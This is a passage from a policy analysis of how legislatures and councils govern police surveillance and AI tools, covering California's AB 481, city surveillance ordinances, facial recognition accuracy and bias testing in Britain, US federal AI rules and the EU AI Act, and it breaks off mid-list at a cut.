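The police first draft a use policy. For each manufacturer's model of equipment, the policy must state the quantity, capabilities, lifespan, cost and authorised uses, the rules for each use, and the training officers need before using it. It must also explain how the police will ensure compliance, which independent people or bodies have oversight, and how the public can complain. It needs to specify sanctions only "if applicable". The police post the draft on their website at least 30 days before any public hearing. The governing body considers it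 in open session and hears public comment.

The governing body may approve the policy only if it makes four findings:

- The equipment is necessary, because no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians.
- The policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety, civil rights and civil liberties.
- Any purchase is reasonably cost effective compared with the alternatives.
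- Past use complied with the policy in force at the time, or the police have corrected any breach.

The wording is demanding, but the statute doesn't specify what evidence a council needs or require written reasons. A council could probably comply formally by reciting the four findings in its ordinance.

Within a year of approval, and every year after, the police must publish a report on each type of equipment. The report covers how and why officers used it, complaints, internal audits, violations, costs and planned purchases. The police must hold a community meeting within 30 days of publishing the report. The governing body then votes on renewal. If a type of equipment has not met the four standards, the body must either change the policy or refuse to renew permission.

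The statute requires an annual vote but, unlike a sunset clause, doesn't say that permission lapses if the vote never takes place. It was stricter about equipment that police already owned before 2022, which they had to stop using if the governing body had not approved a policy within 180 days of receiving it. State agencies, such as the California Highway Patrol, need no vote. They write a policy, publish it and send a copy to the governor.

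### How well police have complied

*California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481* (Lindsay-Poland and Tu, 2026) was written for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against the militarisation of police. Lindsay-Poland and Tu checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, about one agency in five, had posted a policy and every annual report since 2022. A footnote lists nine sheriffs, but Lindsay-Poland and Tu fault two of them elsewhere for missing documents, so seven is probably right.

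At least a dozen agencies had posted no annual report. In 15 counties the sheriff had a general policy but no specific policy for each type of equipment. San Jose's police had created a page for the reports in 2022 but posted only the first. These findings come from campaigners, but anyone can check whether a document is on a website. A missing document doesn't prove that no vote took place, but it makes it harder for residents to find out what their council approved.

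Reports can also omit a lot because the statute doesn't define "use". According to the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), some forces count a rifle or launcher as used only if an officer fired it, whereas San Diego police also report how often officers displayed a firearm and how often they pointed one at somebody. About half of California's sheriffs left out some or all of their assault rifles. The statute exempts standard-issue weapons, but most of these sheriffs had far more officers than rifles, so the exemption is hard to apply to their rifles.

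Some omissions are discovered later. Sacramento's council approved a second policy in 2022 because the first had left out or mislabelled drones, launchers, flashbangs and rifles (CapRadio reported the vote). The police said the errors were accidental.

The law has also forced decisions that nobody had made before. San Francisco police acquired their robots between 2010 and 2017, but the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) acknowledges that the policy required by AB 481 was the department's first to address force by robots. That requirement led to the public argument over using the robots to kill. By October 2026, local hearings on police drones had become fierce across the state, and CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) attributes this partly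 to the same law.

### City surveillance ordinances

Local surveillance ordinances cover the plate readers and face searches that AB 481 omits. Santa Clara County passed the first in 2016, according to EFF. The ordinance required a use policy and approval at a public hearing before an agency could acquire or use surveillance equipment. It also required annual reports. Seattle, Berkeley, Davis and other cities expanded on the model, and the required reports came to cover whether a tool affects some groups more than others.

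Oakland's ordinance grew out of a dispute over a surveillance hub called the Domain Awareness Center. City staff spent years planning it with federal grants before they put it to a public hearing in 2013. Residents objected, and CityLab (2019) reports that emails later showed the center's real purpose was to spy on protesters. The city scaled back the project and created a Privacy Advisory Commission, which examines each proposed tool and advises the council before it votes. Seattle also has a privacy board.

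Elected bodies rarely refuse proposals outright. Secure Justice's *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) looked at seven California ordinances and found that elected bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered an agency to stop using existing equipment. They had sent several proposals back for more work, and usually approved policies after several amendments. A police chief in Davis said the council had so far "approved most of what we've asked for."

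Secure Justice supports these ordinances, and its director, Brian Hofer, co-wrote several of them. Its figures could mean that councils bargain well, or that they approve nearly everything. The amendments suggest bargaining, but the group doesn't count them or show how much they changed. It also treats the absence of disciplinary action as a sign that staff follow the rules, although there would also be none if nobody were checking. The law firm Hogan Lovells and a New York privacy group found significant gains in transparency in "successful jurisdictions" (Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*). That finding is nearly true by definition and gives little idea of how often the ordinances succeed.

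San Diego's experience shows that passing a surveillance ordinance doesn't guarantee that a city will apply it. In 2016 the city began installing streetlights that could record video and sound, and promoted them as a way to save energy. After protests, the mayor had the cameras turned off in September 2020, Gizmodo reports. The council gave final approval to a surveillance ordinance in 2022. Police unions then argued that some of its provisions on misuse might conflict with their contracts, and the city did not apply the ordinance, according to EFF.

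In early 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance before the city had tested it. The amendments exempted security cameras at public facilities, a shared police database and city staff on federal task forces from review by the city's volunteer privacy board, according to Courthouse News. The police had raised the task forces as a problem two years earlier, and Hofer told the San Diego Reader that the police's claims were almost entirely untrue. The city did have practical reasons for caution, as the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst expected the ordinance to take up staff time and warned of operational problems if tools already in use were not approved.

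### How a vote can approve very little

A broad statement of purpose lets police put a tool to new uses without another vote. Under AB 481, police need the council's approval again before they use equipment for a new purpose, in a new manner or through a new user. But if the policy permits drones for "any public safety purpose", almost no later purpose counts as new, so police would rarely need approval for one.

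A policy can also list equipment instead of setting conditions for its use. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) offers a form with a box for each required item, and suggests that police paste in the manufacturer's description and refer back to it for the equipment's capabilities. A police force can complete this form and still leave "authorized uses" vague. ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* reports AFSC's finding that police tend to specify which officers may approve a weapon's use but say much less about when they may do so. It argues that naming an approver provides little control if the policy sets no standard for approval.

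Councillors also need time to read what they are voting on. In 2022 a San Francisco supervisor, Dean Preston, complained that police had posted their proposed equipment policy on a Friday for a hearing on the Monday, though AB 481 requires 30 days (SF Independent Journal). A committee had already discussed the policy six times, but the public had only a weekend to read that text. Having many policies to review can also leave too little time for each. Santa Clara County has written policies for more than 130 types of technology. Some Californian bodies put AB 481 policies on the consent calendar, a list of routine items that members usually pass together without debate. The ACLU and AFSC advise against this.

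Grants and gifts can commit a city before its council knows about them. San Jose police secretly applied for federal money and acquired a drone, then apologised in 2014 after the public found out. AB 481 requires approval before police apply for a grant or accept a donation. It also covers equipment that they borrow or lease, which should include a vendor's free trial of a drone. It doesn't cover free software, such as a chatbot account that an officer opens on a phone.

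Elected bodies find it harder to control police access to systems that others own. AB 481 requires approval for joint use of listed equipment, such as drones and robots, within the council's territory, but it doesn't cover an officer's search of another agency's database. San Francisco's surveillance ordinance covers data from such systems. However, the city can't make laws that obstruct the investigative work of the sheriff or the district attorney, because they are county officers under state law. Each has claimed an exemption by letter, and together they hold 48 exempt technologies, including facial recognition software. AB 481 binds both offices because it is a state law, but only for the equipment on its list.

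Software updates can change a tool after the vote. AB 481 defines a type of equipment by its model number, and a drone keeps the same number when an update lets it follow a person. The new function should still count as use in a new manner if the approved policy was specific enough. San Francisco bans most city departments from using facial recognition but lets them buy products that include it, as long as they don't use that function. A vendor or administrator might need only to change a setting to turn it on, as happened with data sharing in Mountain View. A policy could prevent this by listing the approved functions and requiring a new vote before anyone turns on another.

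### San Francisco's Proposition E

San Francisco passed one of the stricter ordinances in 2019, but voters loosened it for the police in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Office of the Controller, describes the changes.

| Police tool | Under the 2019 ordinance | After Proposition E |
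|---|---|---|
| New surveillance technology | Supervisors approve a use policy first | Police may use it for a year before submitting a policy, then continue until supervisors decide |
| Fixed cameras in public places | Supervisors approve a use policy first | The police chief authorises them |
| Drones in vehicle pursuits | Supervisors approve a use policy first | No approved policy needed, even if software searches the video for faces |
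| Body-worn cameras | Supervisors approve a use policy | No approved policy needed |

The aim was to reduce paperwork and let police adopt useful tools faster. The old process was slow. The supervisors approved their first use policy in July 2021, about two years after the ordinance passed, and the city's technology committee had one full-time employee to administer the ordinance. The same steps applied to an anonymous people counter at a park gate and a drone with facial recognition.

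Under the new rule for trials, officers keep the tool if the supervisors make no decision. The 2019 ordinance had similarly let departments keep older technologies until the supervisors approved or rejected a policy for them. In October 2025, 31 of those technologies still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police, including tracking devices and reconnaissance robots.

The audit warns that the exemptions increase the risk of abuse, but it doesn't show that abuse followed. The policies and reports it tested all predated Proposition E. In December 2024 the supervisors relaxed the ordinance further, replacing an annual report on each technology with one combined report from each department every two years.

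The controller's office recommended matching scrutiny to risk. San Jose already does this: its privacy office can approve low-risk uses after a short review, while high-risk uses require public comment, outreach and a council vote. San Francisco's supervisors rejected the recommendation. They replied that the city had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice and that, for consistency, it treated all surveillance technologies as risky. These answers are hard to reconcile. San Jose's system seems a better use of a council's limited attention.

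The Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the department, is still one check. The supervisors had approved a general drone policy, but commissioners resisted a more detailed police order that critics thought would allow routine patrols and the filming of protests (48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026)).

### Objections to deciding in advance

Critics doubt that councillors can judge the technology. Secure Justice partly agrees, warning that an ordinance alone will not make elected members or their staff experts, so it recommends a specialist commission like Oakland's. Berkeley's Police Accountability Board asked a law centre at the University of California to review a proposed drone programme, and Maftah (2026) presented the review. San Jose employs four full-time staff and one part-timer on privacy and AI. A small town may have none of these resources, but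 it could use another city's analysis.

New Jersey legislators want to study police AI before they limit it. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports on two bills that an Assembly committee heard in October 2026. One would have the attorney general assess which facial recognition tools police can obtain and how accurate they are, then recommend a statewide policy. The other would order a similar study of AI, and it calls for a policy requiring officers to check AI-written reports for accuracy and completeness. Joe Danielson, who chairs the committee, wants to help police use the technology while protecting privacy and public trust.

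This is a reasonable answer to the problem of expertise, and a statewide study would spare hundreds of towns from each doing their own. But a study alone would not restrict the tools, and police will probably come to rely on them more while the attorney general prepares the study. The legislature could reduce that risk by adding temporary limits that expire once it acts on the findings.

Some opponents of police militarisation think AB 481 makes weak policies look legitimate by putting them to a public vote, since a force can then cite the ordinance as proof of public consent. AFSC replies that police acquired military equipment for decades before the law, mostly without resistance, and that people can't contest what they don't know about. But AFSC also found that most elected officials, in conservative and liberal areas alike, avoid limiting police powers unless residents organise, which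 gives the critics some support. A vote is therefore weaker evidence of consent where few people knew it was taking place.

Police and their supporters also argue that delay can lead to deaths. After the first San Francisco vote on robots, the police chief at the time, William Scott, said the department needed the option in case of mass violence. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, describes a California department that withdrew even a request to research drones after organised opposition, and leaves open whether that was good oversight or an unnecessary obstacle. Deaths caused by such delays are hard to count because nobody can know what a drone would have found.

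An exception to the approval rule can deal with emergencies. San Francisco's ordinance lets a department use an unapproved tool when someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The department must stop using it within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60. Auditors found six such reports from the police, of which one was eight days late and another 45. AB 481 has no such exception, so a force that might need to borrow a neighbouring force's robot during a siege has to get the loan approved in advance. That gives it a good reason to write a policy early, but it also strongly tempts the force to make the policy broad.

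## Testing and impact assessment before deployment

A council can approve a police tool without knowing how often it makes mistakes. California's AB 481, for example, requires findings on necessity and cost but no accuracy test. A mandate can require the police force to test the tool and study its likely effects before first use. The wording of that mandate also matters, because a force that says it has "tested" its software may have tested a different version or setting, or the software may have failed the test.

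### What a force should have to prove

For live facial recognition, a force needs to know two rates. The recognition rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system picks out as they pass. The false alert rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Lowering the match threshold raises both, so finding more people on the watchlist this way also means more false alerts.

Error rates from a facial recognition test are useful only if the test used the same match threshold as the police force will use, a watchlist of the same length, and faces filmed in similar conditions. The force also needs separate rates for each sex and each main ethnic group, since a low average can hide a high error rate in one group. A comparable test for AI software that writes police reports from recordings would check each report against its recording and count the facts that the software invented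 or left out.

Even an accurate system may find few people beyond those officers would have found anyway. The police force should therefore state before deployment what benefit it expects and how it will measure that benefit. The impact assessment weighs the expected benefit against how both errors and correct matches would affect the people scanned.

Four provisions make a testing mandate binding. The mandate specifies the test, including the software version and settings, sets a numerical pass mark, and assigns the test to someone whom neither the vendor nor the police force controls. It also forbids deployment until the tool passes, and requires a new test whenever the software or the threshold changes. If the mandate requires only that a force test for accuracy and bias, the force can comply by running a test and then deploy the tool even if it fails.

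### False alerts among 470,000 people

The Croydon pilot, in which more than 470,000 people walked past fixed cameras, shows how much depends on the threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) gives error rates for the NEC software that police in London and South Wales were using at the time. About 400 volunteers mixed with the crowds at five real deployments in summer 2022 and walked past the cameras some 4,000 times. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, where Mansfield works, then ran the footage against 178,000 custody photographs and scaled the results down to a watchlist of 10,000.

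At a threshold of 0.60, the estimated false alert rate was 0.014%. At 0.56 it was 0.065%. Applied to Croydon, these rates give:

- 470,000 × 0.014% = about 66 false alerts
- 470,000 × 0.065% = about 306 false alerts

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 multiplies the estimated number of people wrongly flagged by nearly five. The estimates also rise with a longer list, reaching about 102 at 0.60 and 475 at 0.56 with 15,537 names, the average in London in 2024–25. But a force has a reason to choose the lower threshold, because the system recognised 94% of the volunteers on its list at 0.56 and only 85% at 0.60.

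The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same footage to test the software that Essex Police use. Corsight scores matches on a different scale from NEC, so the two systems' thresholds aren't comparable.

| Software and watchlist | Threshold | People on the list recognised | False alert rate | False alerts among 470,000 people |
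|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, 10,000 faces | 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | About 306 |
| NEC, 10,000 faces | 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | About 66 |
| NEC, 10,000 faces | 0.64 | 79% | Below 0.004% | Fewer than 19 |
| Corsight, 18,000 faces | 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | About 566 |
| Corsight, 18,000 faces | 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | About 82 |
| Corsight, 18,000 faces | 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | About 24 |

The Metropolitan Police reported just one false alert in Croydon. Its account of the pilot doesn't give the threshold. The result would fit a threshold of 0.64 or higher, but newer software or shorter watchlists could also explain it. The estimates are rough because the figure for 0.60 is based on ten false alerts among a few volunteers.

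In Britain, the College of Policing's guidance suggests that the false alert rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. In Croydon, a system could have met that standard while wrongly flagging almost 470 people, so the standard is very lenient for a busy street.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

In the NEC test, six volunteers triggered false alerts at 0.60 under the standard settings. Four were Black, two were Asian and none were white, but six is too few to show a statistically significant difference. At 0.56 the number rose to 33, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. The difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant at this setting. Women and men triggered false alerts in nearly equal numbers.

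Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarises the result as showing no significant difference between groups at some settings. That is accurate, but it reassures the public only if the force must use those settings. Finding no significant difference among six people is also weak evidence that the system treats everyone alike.

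The Corsight test shows why a pass mark should apply to each group. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 faces on the list, the average false alert rate was 1 in 1,900, well within the College's guidance, but the rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well outside it. Only ten volunteers triggered false alerts at that setting, so the rate for Black women is very uncertain. A mandate based only on the average, however, would not prompt anyone to check it.

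The largest differences appeared in retrospective facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images, so any match above the threshold was wrong.

| Group | Corsight live system, threshold 50 | Cognitec retrospective system, threshold 0.8 |
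|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.00% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 0.44% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 2.67% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.59% | 0.4% |
| White women | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| White men | 0.00% | 0.0% |

Both columns show the share of attempts that produced a false match against about 180,000 images. Readers can't use them to rank the two products because the thresholds and tasks differ.

In a retrospective search, a false match mainly harms someone already in the database, who may become a suspect in a crime committed by a stranger. Raising the Cognitec threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but it also reduced correct matches to 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The software probably performs worse in practice than in the test, because the test photographs were mostly clear, whereas investigators often have a poor still from a security camera,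 and because the real database holds roughly a hundred times as many images.

### A failed test and a reversed decision

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. The council and the Home Office have refused to say what threshold police now use.

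Police argued that a match from the database is only a lead, which a trained operator and an investigator both check before anyone acts. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But nobody has said how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, so it is impossible to tell how much the higher threshold reduced detection. The number of people police questioned because of a false match is also unknown.

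The public heard about the bias in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the department has bought a new algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current one. Police had reissued their training and guidance. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney says the office, which regulates data protection, had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

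Britain had a named test and a competent outside tester, but no pass mark and no duty to stop using the tool. The tool's users could therefore decide how much bias to accept. A duty to publish results promptly would at least have made them defend that decision in public.

### What *Bridges* requires of an equality assessment

British law obliges a police force to find out whether its software is biased. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty. It also faulted the rules on whom the force could look for and where.

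The force had written an equality assessment before trialling the software, but had not considered that it might make more errors for women or for people from ethnic minorities. The lower court excused this because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the equality duty exists to make an authority look for information that it might otherwise miss. The force lost because it had never checked for bias, either directly or through an independent expert. The court did not find that the software was biased.

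The manufacturer had declined to disclose its training data on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The judges understood why, but held that the force could not pass its legal duty to a supplier. They also rejected the argument that an officer's check of each match was enough, since people make mistakes when they identify faces and the check did not show whether the software was biased. The force's figures on past alerts were of little help because it had deleted the images of people who triggered no alert, so nobody could calculate error rates for the whole crowd.

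The force's data protection impact assessment failed for a related reason. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires such an assessment to identify the risks to people's rights and the measures that will address them. South Wales Police had assumed that its rules complied with Article 8 on private life. The court found that they did not, so the assessment had overlooked the risks created by the gaps in those rules.

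*Bridges* gives the public a right to a serious inquiry, but not to a particular result. A force can commission a test, find a disparity, consider it properly and still deploy the system. It may then face a separate discrimination claim, but the equality duty itself doesn't set a standard that the test results must meet.

### Evidence from the vendor

Part of the evidence in Essex Police's equality assessment came from the supplier. The February 2026 version lists independent studies alongside results that the supplier provided during procurement to support the force's equality duty (Essex Police, 2026). The force had also promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep error rates even between groups, campaigners pointed out. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that they traced that number to the laboratory's test of NEC's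 software, whereas Essex uses Corsight's. A threshold of 60 later turned out to work well for Corsight too, but the force could not have known that from the NEC test.

In March 2026, Cambridge University researchers published a study of facial recognition that Essex Police had commissioned. Computer Weekly reports that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black participants than those of other ethnicities. Essex paused its deployments, and the Information Commissioner's Office made the pause public (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). By then, the force had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

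This disparity is of a different kind from the one in the national database. Essex Police (2026) later stressed that neither Cambridge nor the NPL found excessive false identification, but in the NPL's test that reassurance depends on the threshold. Differences in false alerts between groups were not significant at 55 and above, but they were at 50 and below, and Black women had the highest rate. A wanted Black man was also more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. Police using the system could therefore enforce the law unequally even when every alert was correct, and a pass mark that covers only false alerts would not detect this.

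The force prepared to resume after revising its policies and updating the software, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). An update may well fix the problem, but only a new test can show that it has. The regulator wants all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is put on a watchlist, according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026).

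American local governments rely heavily on what vendors tell them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a questionnaire created by the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local agencies. The questionnaire has 23 open questions for AI vendors about matters such as training data and performance. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

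Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results. Most of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset that an outsider could check. One vendor answered the question about performance by claiming a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time, which does not show whether the reports are correct. Vendors did much better at describing what their products were for.

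The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors treated the form partly as advertising, feared that competitors would obtain it through public records requests, and often built on another company's model whose training data they had never seen. The study covers local government AI generally, not only policing. The forms were also voluntary, and mandatory disclosure might produce fuller answers. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the forms to start a conversation and relying on audits or trials for evidence, which seems right for any tool that can lead to an arrest.

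### Who should set the pass mark

An independent laboratory can measure an error rate, but how many false alerts to accept for each arrest is a political question. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) put such questions to 15 police representatives, 11 community representatives and four academics at a one-day workshop. Mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias, and rated each as low risk, medium risk with strict checks, or unacceptable.

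The paper says participants rejected three uses, but "rejected" here means that the average rating was above medium. Only predicting reoffending was unacceptable to every group that rated it. Participants objected to the idea itself and doubted that a better algorithm would fix the problem. Groups disagreed about using AI to predict who will become a victim and to advise on whether to continue an investigation.

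All three groups that rated live facial recognition called it medium risk. They wanted police to use it only for serious crime, to check both the watchlist and the software for bias, and to publish the results. London's list of eligible offence types, which includes theft and drugs, would probably not meet the serious crime condition.

These ratings aren't a public mandate, because the organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on race and so missed people who refuse to work with the police. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as support for any technology would misuse it. The method is more useful than the ratings, since participants without technical training began by asking whether a tool works at all and who would benefit. A similar group could consider a table showing the missed suspects and false alerts at each threshold, and advise a council on where to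 set the threshold.

### The US federal minimum practices

The US government has written many of these steps into a rule for its own agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum applies stricter requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It does not bind city or state police.

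Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. They must also monitor it, train its operators, keep a human accountable, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and consult users and the public. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not help develop the system must review it, though the reviewer can work for the same agency. The memorandum gave agencies a year to apply these practices and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply.

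That is a real duty not to deploy, but the memorandum does not define a passing result. It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. A separate exemption covers pilots of limited size and length. The waiver and the exemption both have sensible uses, but the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants the tool, and "critical operations" could describe most of what an enforcement agency does.

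Mobile Fortify shows how the rule worked in an early case. Immigration agents use this phone app to photograph people's faces and compare them with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both began using it in May 2025, a month after the memorandum. In the federal AI inventory released in January 2026, both agencies classed the app as high-impact and already deployed. According to ICE's entry, its impact assessment and monitoring arrangements were still unfinished.

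Agents had been using the app on people in the street for about eight months before ICE finished studying how it might affect those people. ICE could point out that the one-year grace period had not yet expired. An error could have severe consequences. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive even if the person had a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If the grace period had covered only older systems, agencies would have had to assess anything new before launching it.

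### What the Croydon pilot can show

A pilot can show things that a laboratory test can't, such as how officers respond to alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. The force also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%. The one false alert led to a brief stop.

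The arrests are good evidence that fixed cameras can find wanted people. They include a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. But the figures do not show how many of the 173 people arrested would have been caught anyway, or how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Earlier deployments in Croydon seem to have produced more arrests for each face scanned. According to a critical statement published by the Greater London Authority, they led to 133 arrests from 128,518 faces, or about one per 970 faces, compared with about one per 2,700 during the pilot. The two counts may have used different methods, but the force should explain the difference before it treats the pilot as a model.

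The fall in crime is much weaker evidence. The force compared crime in one area with crime there a year earlier and reported no comparison area, so the fall could reflect a wider trend. It chose Croydon because crime there was high, and unusually high crime often falls without any intervention. The 15 fixed cameras also followed two years of temporary deployments, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), so the earlier period wasn't free of the technology.

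At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras would have run for only about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. They could still have reduced crime, by removing prolific offenders or by deterring people who did not know when the cameras were on. But teams of officers were on the street during every operation, and their presence may also have reduced crime, so the pilot can't separate these explanations.

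The force could have designed a better test by listing several eligible hotspots, choosing at random which ones received cameras first, and comparing crime in the two groups. It could also have sent similar numbers of officers to both groups and published its measures of success before the test began.

The force has instead treated the result as settled. It kept the Croydon cameras and in June 2026 announced the expansion into the West End. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, Sir Mark Rowley cites the arrests and the fall in crime in Croydon as proof that the technology works. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that critics accuse police of "rushing ahead" without regulation. The force could still get better evidence from the expansion if it staggered the introduction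 across sites in random order.

### The handheld pilot

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police began piloting facial recognition on officers' phones, again before Parliament had passed the promised law.

In the laboratory's 2023 test of NEC software for this purpose, the correct image ranked first whenever the person was in the database. But the system had no match threshold at the time and always returned the six closest faces, so a search for someone who was not in the database would have produced six wrong candidates for the officer to reject. Mansfield found that a threshold of 0.66 would have removed these wrong candidates, apart from matches between identical twins, while losing only five correct results.

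A mandate for the pilot should therefore set a threshold and an end date, and require officers to record searches that find nobody as well as those that lead to an arrest. It should also state in advance what result would make the force stop, because a pilot without these terms is an ordinary deployment on a smaller scale.

### General-purpose AI and approval for one purpose

All these tests assume that the tool has a fixed task. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiments.

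A face-matching system gives an answer that is right or wrong, so a tester can count its errors. A language model can summarise a witness statement, rank emergency calls or assess a suspect, and an officer can switch from one task to another by typing a new instruction. Summarising has no single error rate, and a summary may contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving something out. A good result on burglary reports is also weak evidence that the model will handle domestic abuse reports well.

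Human review is also a weaker safeguard here. An officer can quickly judge whether two photographs match, but to check a summary of 300 pages properly, the officer has to read all 300, which removes most of the time saved. Bias is also harder to measure when it appears in a choice of words, for example if the software calls one group "aggressive" and another "distressed".

Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools where they exist and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed suitable tests. An independent body would decide when there was enough evidence, and would re-evaluate a system whenever its model changed. These proposals would cover any product built on a general-purpose model, including one that a vendor sells for a single task.

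The last point may go too far. If a product only drafts reports from body-camera audio, a tester can compare a few hundred drafts with the recordings and count the invented details and serious omissions. Such a test would miss some errors, but so do face-matching tests. Relins and Birks would answer that the possible errors are too varied for any sample to capture, which is a stronger objection to a tool that assesses risk than to one that transcribes speech.

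The argument is most convincing against approving a general assistant once, for "administrative support", and letting officers decide what that includes. A summary written to save time can later become the document a supervisor reads when deciding whether a child is in danger. A workable mandate would approve each task separately, require a test of the particular model version on that task, and block everything else. Police would lose some of the flexibility that makes these assistants attractive, and someone would have to pay for repeated testing as vendors replace their models.

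## Conditions and sign-off for each use of surveillance AI

Even with a well-tested tool, officers can search for the wrong person or act for a trivial reason. A mandate can guard against this by stating, for each use, what must be true before officers start, who has to agree, where and for how long the tool may run, and what officers must check before they act on a result.

### Closed lists and open phrases

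An open-ended condition such as "public safety" rules out little except private use. A closed list of purposes or offences lets an outsider check whether a use was permitted, and it makes the legislature decide in advance which crimes justify the intrusion.

A list with one broad entry can still be very loose. The table applies the enforceability test to five triggers, ordered from loosest to strictest.

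| Mandate | Trigger | A use that would clearly break it |
|---|---|---|
| A typical open policy on number-plate searches | Any law enforcement purpose | An officer looks up a spouse |
| Hungarian law on searches of facial images, since April 2025 | Suspicion of any offence, however minor, by an unknown person | Police identify someone they suspect of nothing |
| Ohio law on drones over public areas, since October 2026 | Reasonable suspicion of criminal activity in the area | Police watch a quiet park, and no other exception applies |
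| EU AI Act, Article 26(10), on searches after the event | A link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person | Police run all of a station's footage through the software to see who was there |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, on live identification | A listed serious crime, certain victims and missing people, or a specific grave threat | Police scan a crowd for a shoplifter |

A closed list misses cases that nobody foresaw, and it gives officers a reason to describe an incident as a more serious offence than it was. An approver can limit this by asking for evidence of the offence they name.

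### A live search under Article 5

Suppose detectives want to scan faces at a railway station to find a man suspected of armed robbery. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's copy of the provision, starts from a ban. Police may not use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

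- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying a person suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

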